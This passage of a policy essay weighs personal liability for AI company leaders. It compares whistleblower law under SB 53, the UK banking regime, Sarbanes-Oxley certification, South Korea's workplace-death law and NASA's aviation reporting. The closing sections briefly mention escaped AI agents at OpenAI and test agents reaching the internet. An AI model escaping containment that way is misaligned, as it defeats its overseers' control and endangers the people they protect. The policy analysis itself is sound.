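Whistleblowers can make ignorance riskier for a leader. Suppose that in variant C, where the chief executive ordered staff to write nothing down, the chance of liability is 10% if nobody talks and 60% if a tester testifies about the order. With the numbers used earlier, asking for the report becomes the better choice only if the chief executive thinks a tester is at least 60% likely to come forward. Few testers will come forward if doing so would end their careers.

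SB 53 protects some of them. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further:

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
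| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and legal fees | A complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

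The safety team in the hospital example would qualify under SB 53, since assessing such risks is its job. An engineer on another team who saw the report by chance might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill specifically protects someone who goes to a journalist.

It is less clear what the team could report. To report a catastrophic risk under SB 53, a tester would need reasonable cause to think that network attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would be easier to report that the company had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. But if the framework let the chief executive overrule the team, doing so would not break it, and a tester who thought the decision was terrible would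 have to show a catastrophic risk instead. The federal bill might help more in that case, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and expressly covers a failure to respond to a danger.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors on reports at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director a report accuses. These requirements could get a warning past a manager who wanted to stop it. But in the running example, the chief executive released the model after three days, and a quarterly update might not reach the board until about the time the hospital lost its network. A tester with an urgent warning should directly contact someone who can act on it.

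Retaliation is also hard to prove when it takes the form of a dull assignment or a reorganised team. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the mistreatment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

### Staff who leave

Some staff resign instead. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua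 Bengio publicly urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

A public resignation can alert far more people to a danger than an internal memo can, and someone who has left can't be threatened with dismissal. But a resignation is usually weak evidence against a particular leader. A statement that a company is irresponsible doesn't show what its chief executive knew about a given model, and a Delaware court would probably consider it too general to be a red flag. A letter to the board that identified a test result, the date the chief executive received it and the decision that followed would be much more useful to a prosecutor or a shareholder.

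Leaving can also put the people who might be hurt at greater risk. Someone who resigns can no longer see new results, object to the next release or use the company's internal channel, and their replacement may be less willing to argue. If the most worried testers leave first, leaders will hear fewer warnings and find it easier to say truthfully that nobody told them. Staying makes most sense for someone who can still change a decision by objecting, or who can make sure that the person deciding has read the report. A tester whose warnings are routinely suppressed by managers would do more by reporting to the attorney general before resigning than by just leaving.

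## Results where leaders already face personal liability

A leader who becomes personally liable may ask more questions, or may make sure nobody can prove what they knew. Three countries have tried personal liability on a large scale: Britain for senior bankers, the United States for executives who sign company accounts, and South Korea for employers whose workers die. American aviation, by contrast, protects people who report their own mistakes.

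### British bankers

Few senior bankers faced any legal penalty after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because committees had made most of the important decisions and no individual was responsible for them. The UK Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, to change this. Each senior manager at a bank now needs a regulator's approval before starting the job and has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. When the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it proves that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes this as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

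This is close to a negligence standard, so a manager can be liable for a problem they never heard about. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, much as Slabe's proposed offence would require of AI companies, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

The regulators seem to have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready. A chief executive who accepted a manager's word that an AI model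 had passed its tests would be in a similar position. But the fine was small for a bank executive and came five years after the failure.

Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 created a separate crime for senior managers, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the manager took a decision, or failed to stop one, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that job, and the decision must have caused the failure. The offence has been in force since 2016, apparently without any prosecutions. It requires proof of awareness, gross fault and causation, which are also the main obstacles to a manslaughter charge in the hospital example, so a copy of section 36 for AI companies would probably go unused too.

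The regulators are fairly positive about how bankers have responded. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed 120 firms, and about 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. A bigger weakness is that the firms were answering their own supervisor, and few would want to admit that the regime had changed nothing. The PRA also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime.

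The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, had reviewed the regime a year earlier. It interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Mondaq's *FCA to increase focus on SMCR conduct rules* describes evidence that firms had tightened their approval of new products, which may have made them more cautious about innovation. This did not worry the FCA, and a regulator trying to slow reckless AI releases might even welcome it. The FCA also found some signs that candidates were harder to recruit, and the PRA's evaluation identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

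In April 2026 the regulators simplified the regime. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists the changes, including those to criminal record checks, references and the rule on temporary cover for absent managers. This first phase left the duty to take reasonable steps in place. A second phase needs legislation, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out the government's plans. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) reports a widespread appetite to streamline the regime "without undermining its benefits", which suggests that most firms have come to accept it.

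### Signatures on American accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify personally that their company's financial reports are accurate, and to vouch for the internal controls behind them. Section 906 requires a second certificate and sets criminal penalties of up to 10 years in prison for knowingly signing a false one, or 20 years for doing so wilfully. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argues for criminalising recklessness as well.

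Because no chief executive can check every figure in a large company's accounts, many companies require lower-level managers to sign certificates for their own figures. The chief executive relies on these when signing the final certificate. This gives each manager a reason to check their figures and gives the chief executive evidence of having taken care. It could also discourage people from speaking up, because an accountant who knows that a superior has already signed a false certificate may feel that reporting the fraud is no longer their responsibility.

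The first chief executive charged under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a rehabilitation hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a derivative suit ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion over the same fraud. Civil enforcement of the certificates has also been weak. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) summarises a study which found that the overwhelming majority of certification cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, named executives of smaller companies. The study concluded that the SEC had not pursued violations of section 302 as a regulator should.

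Investors did not seem to value the signatures much either. In June 2002 the SEC ordered executives at 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* used the order as a natural experiment and found that investors did not react to either certification or a failure to certify. But investors may already have known which companies had unreliable accounts, and share prices can't show whether executives read the figures more carefully before signing.

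After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that had manipulated their earnings most aggressively produced more reliable quarterly figures. Companies also became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts, which is a common sign of manipulation. It is hard to tell how much executives' certification of the accounts contributed, because Congress changed the rules for auditors and internal controls at the same time. Executives can also reach a profit target without falsifying anything, for example by postponing research. Certification does little to prevent this, since the accounts are accurate. Crews and Wilson, in *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, review nearly two decades of studies and treat this "real" earnings management separately from manipulation of the accounts.

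More worryingly, complying with all of the act's rules seems to have made it easier for chief executives to avoid blame when their companies had to correct published accounts. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies that had to meet every requirement with companies that had a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from a key provision. After announcing a correction, exempt companies became 45% more likely than before to replace their chief executive, while companies that had to meet every requirement became 26% less likely. The study covers the whole package of rules rather than the signature alone, but an AI company with an impressive safety process might well find it easier to keep a chief executive who had released a dangerous model.

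### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is the harshest of these laws. It covers owners, "responsible managing officers" and companies, and applies to harmful products and public facilities as well as workplaces (KLRI, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, English translation, 2021). The person in charge of a business must set up and fund a system for finding and fixing hazards. If they neglect these duties and someone dies, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000. The prosecutor does not have to prove they knew about the particular danger.

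The act took effect in January 2022, and by June 2026 trial courts had given judgment on 228 defendants, including companies. 장 (2026), in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*, reports that the courts imposed 107 prison sentences but suspended 98 of them, so nine people faced immediate prison. They fined 75 defendants and acquitted 16. Of the 85 managers whose convictions were final, three received immediate prison terms. The average fine for a company in these cases was 98 million won (roughly $74,000), or 2% of the maximum.

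Many investigations take a long time to reach court, if they ever do. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service found that 917 of 1,252 cases were still unresolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The acquittal rate was 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for criminal cases in general. Leaders convicted after repeated deaths may still avoid prison. On 24 November 2026 a court suspended the two-year sentence of the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker where accidents at one plant had killed five workers since the act took effect. 김 (2026), in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*, expects debate over whether the act works to continue.

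The closest case to an ignored safety evaluation is that of Aricell, a lithium battery maker. A fire at its factory killed 23 workers in June 2024. Batteries had exploded there three times between November 2021 and March 2022. Two days before the fire, another battery from the same production period as those in the fire exploded. The company had written rules for assessing risks but had not done an assessment since 2023. A trial court sentenced the chief executive to 15 years in prison, the heaviest sentence under the act at the time. An appeals court reduced the term to four years, which the Supreme Court upheld in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026).

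According to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*, the Supreme Court also explained that responsibility for a company's safety lies with whoever has the final say over organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety chief can take over this duty only if given comparable authority, and the top executive remains responsible for decisions that only the top executive can make. In variant A, the chief executive made such a decision, so appointing a head of safety would not have helped them. The court also refused to count Aricell's written procedure, because it did not address the specific danger of making lithium batteries.

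In other cases, delegation has protected leaders. In February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of Sampyo Industries over a quarry collapse that happened two days after the act took effect. A separate chief executive ran the company's safety organisation and budget, and the court found too little evidence that the chairman had ordered the dangerous digging method (Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*). After a mechanic died at an air cargo company in Incheon, the court acquitted the chief executive and gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and a team leader (서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026)). A lawyer quoted by Asia Business Daily said legislators had passed the act because courts were punishing only plant managers while headquarters neglected safety.

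The best study of the act's effects, by Park, Woo and Lee, found little improvement. It used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. The act at first covered companies with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won, and the study compared these with smaller ones not yet covered. If the act worked quickly, injuries and deaths should have fallen more in the first group. The study found no statistically significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths, although disease rates in construction did fall.

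Two years is a short time to judge a law when convictions under it take years. The smaller companies also knew the act would cover them from January 2024. If they prepared early, the comparison would understate the act's effect. So the study is good evidence against a large, immediate drop in deaths, but not against a smaller or slower one.

More recent figures look better. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the number of deaths in the first nine months of each year:

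| Year | Deaths, January to September |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

Most of the fall came in 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, deaths fell by an average of about 3.6% a year, not much faster than before the act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) records a fall from 1,476 deaths in 2000 to 828 in 2021, or about 2.7% a year, while the insured workforce roughly doubled. (The two series count deaths slightly differently.) The 20% fall in 2026 is much harder to explain as a continuation of the earlier trend, but it coincided with stricter government inspections and stronger safety measures at workplaces, so inspections may have contributed more than prosecutions.

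Companies have reacted to the act by increasing their safety budgets faster than their research budgets as chief executives' exposure to punishment has grown, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). But some of the early effort went into paperwork. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes complaints, soon after the act took effect, that everyone was looking for ways to avoid responsibility if an accident happened.

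Park and Hahn's *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (2024) uses game theory to show that heavier liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents. In the paper's model, the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers. An AI chief executive has almost complete control over whether to release a model but much less over what customers do with it, so liability seems more likely to work for release decisions than for customer use.

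### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives any fine or suspension for someone who reports a violation within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident,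 and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still find that the person broke the rules.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has collected about two million in all. NASA uses them to alert airlines, airports and the FAA to hazards such as confusing runway signs. Nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented, because flying has become far safer since 1976 but aircraft have also gained better navigation equipment and automatic warnings of nearby ground and traffic. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because pilots choose whether to report and have a personal reason to do so. But it does show that people will describe their own mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them.

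The protection would be of little use to a reckless leader. A similar scheme could help an engineer who accidentally gave test agents a route to the internet, but the chief executive in variant A deliberately overruled the safety team.

### What an AI law could borrow

Naming the responsible person should be easier at an AI developer than at a bank, because only a handful of people decide on major releases. The Korean cases show why the law should look at real authority as well as job titles. Otherwise a company could appoint a head of safety who takes the blame but can't stop a release.

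A personal signature could also work well if the chief executive had to certify before each release that they had read the original test results and that the release complied with the company's safety framework. In variants B and C, the chief executive could not honestly sign, because they had seen no results. People can be honestly mistaken about a large company's accounts when they certify them, but they generally know whether they have read a report. In variant A, the certificate would at least establish what the chief executive knew. The law should not accept a chain of certificates from junior managers as a substitute, or the chief executive in variant B could sign by relying on an assurance from the manager who hid the result.

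Protected reporting would be most useful for near misses. If OpenAI's staff had told a neutral body about the escaped agents they saw in May, that body might have warned other developers well before the Hugging Face attack. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess where an incident happened. The scheme would also have to protect staff from their employer, whereas pilots mainly need protection from the FAA.

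### What AI companies lack

Researchers struggled to tell whether South Korea's act was working, even with hundreds of workplace deaths a year to study. Disasters caused by AI models are much rarer. If serious ones would otherwise happen about once a year, and a new law halved the rate, we would expect about five over the next ten years instead of ten. But even if the law did nothing, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer. Legislators would do better to track things that happen more often, such as how long companies take to respond to a bad test result or how often they release a model over an objection.

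Personal liability in the other industries also relies on an established regulator. British regulators approve senior bankers before they start work, and Korean inspectors visit factories. The FAA's promise to waive a suspension matters to pilots only because the FAA can suspend them. No American agency licenses AI developers or routinely inspects their test results, and the European Union's fines apply only to companies.

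The lack of agreed standards may be the hardest problem. Accountants have detailed rules for preparing accurate accounts, whereas engineers still disagree about which safeguards make a powerful model safe enough to release. Aricell's chief executive got a much shorter sentence on appeal partly because the safety rules did not clearly require an emergency exit on every floor, and AI safeguards are far less settled. But the courts still convicted him for failing to set up a procedure that dealt with the known dangers of lithium. An AI law could similarly punish a leader for having no working procedure to get test results to the person deciding on a release, even while experts disagree about how much danger a particular score indicates.
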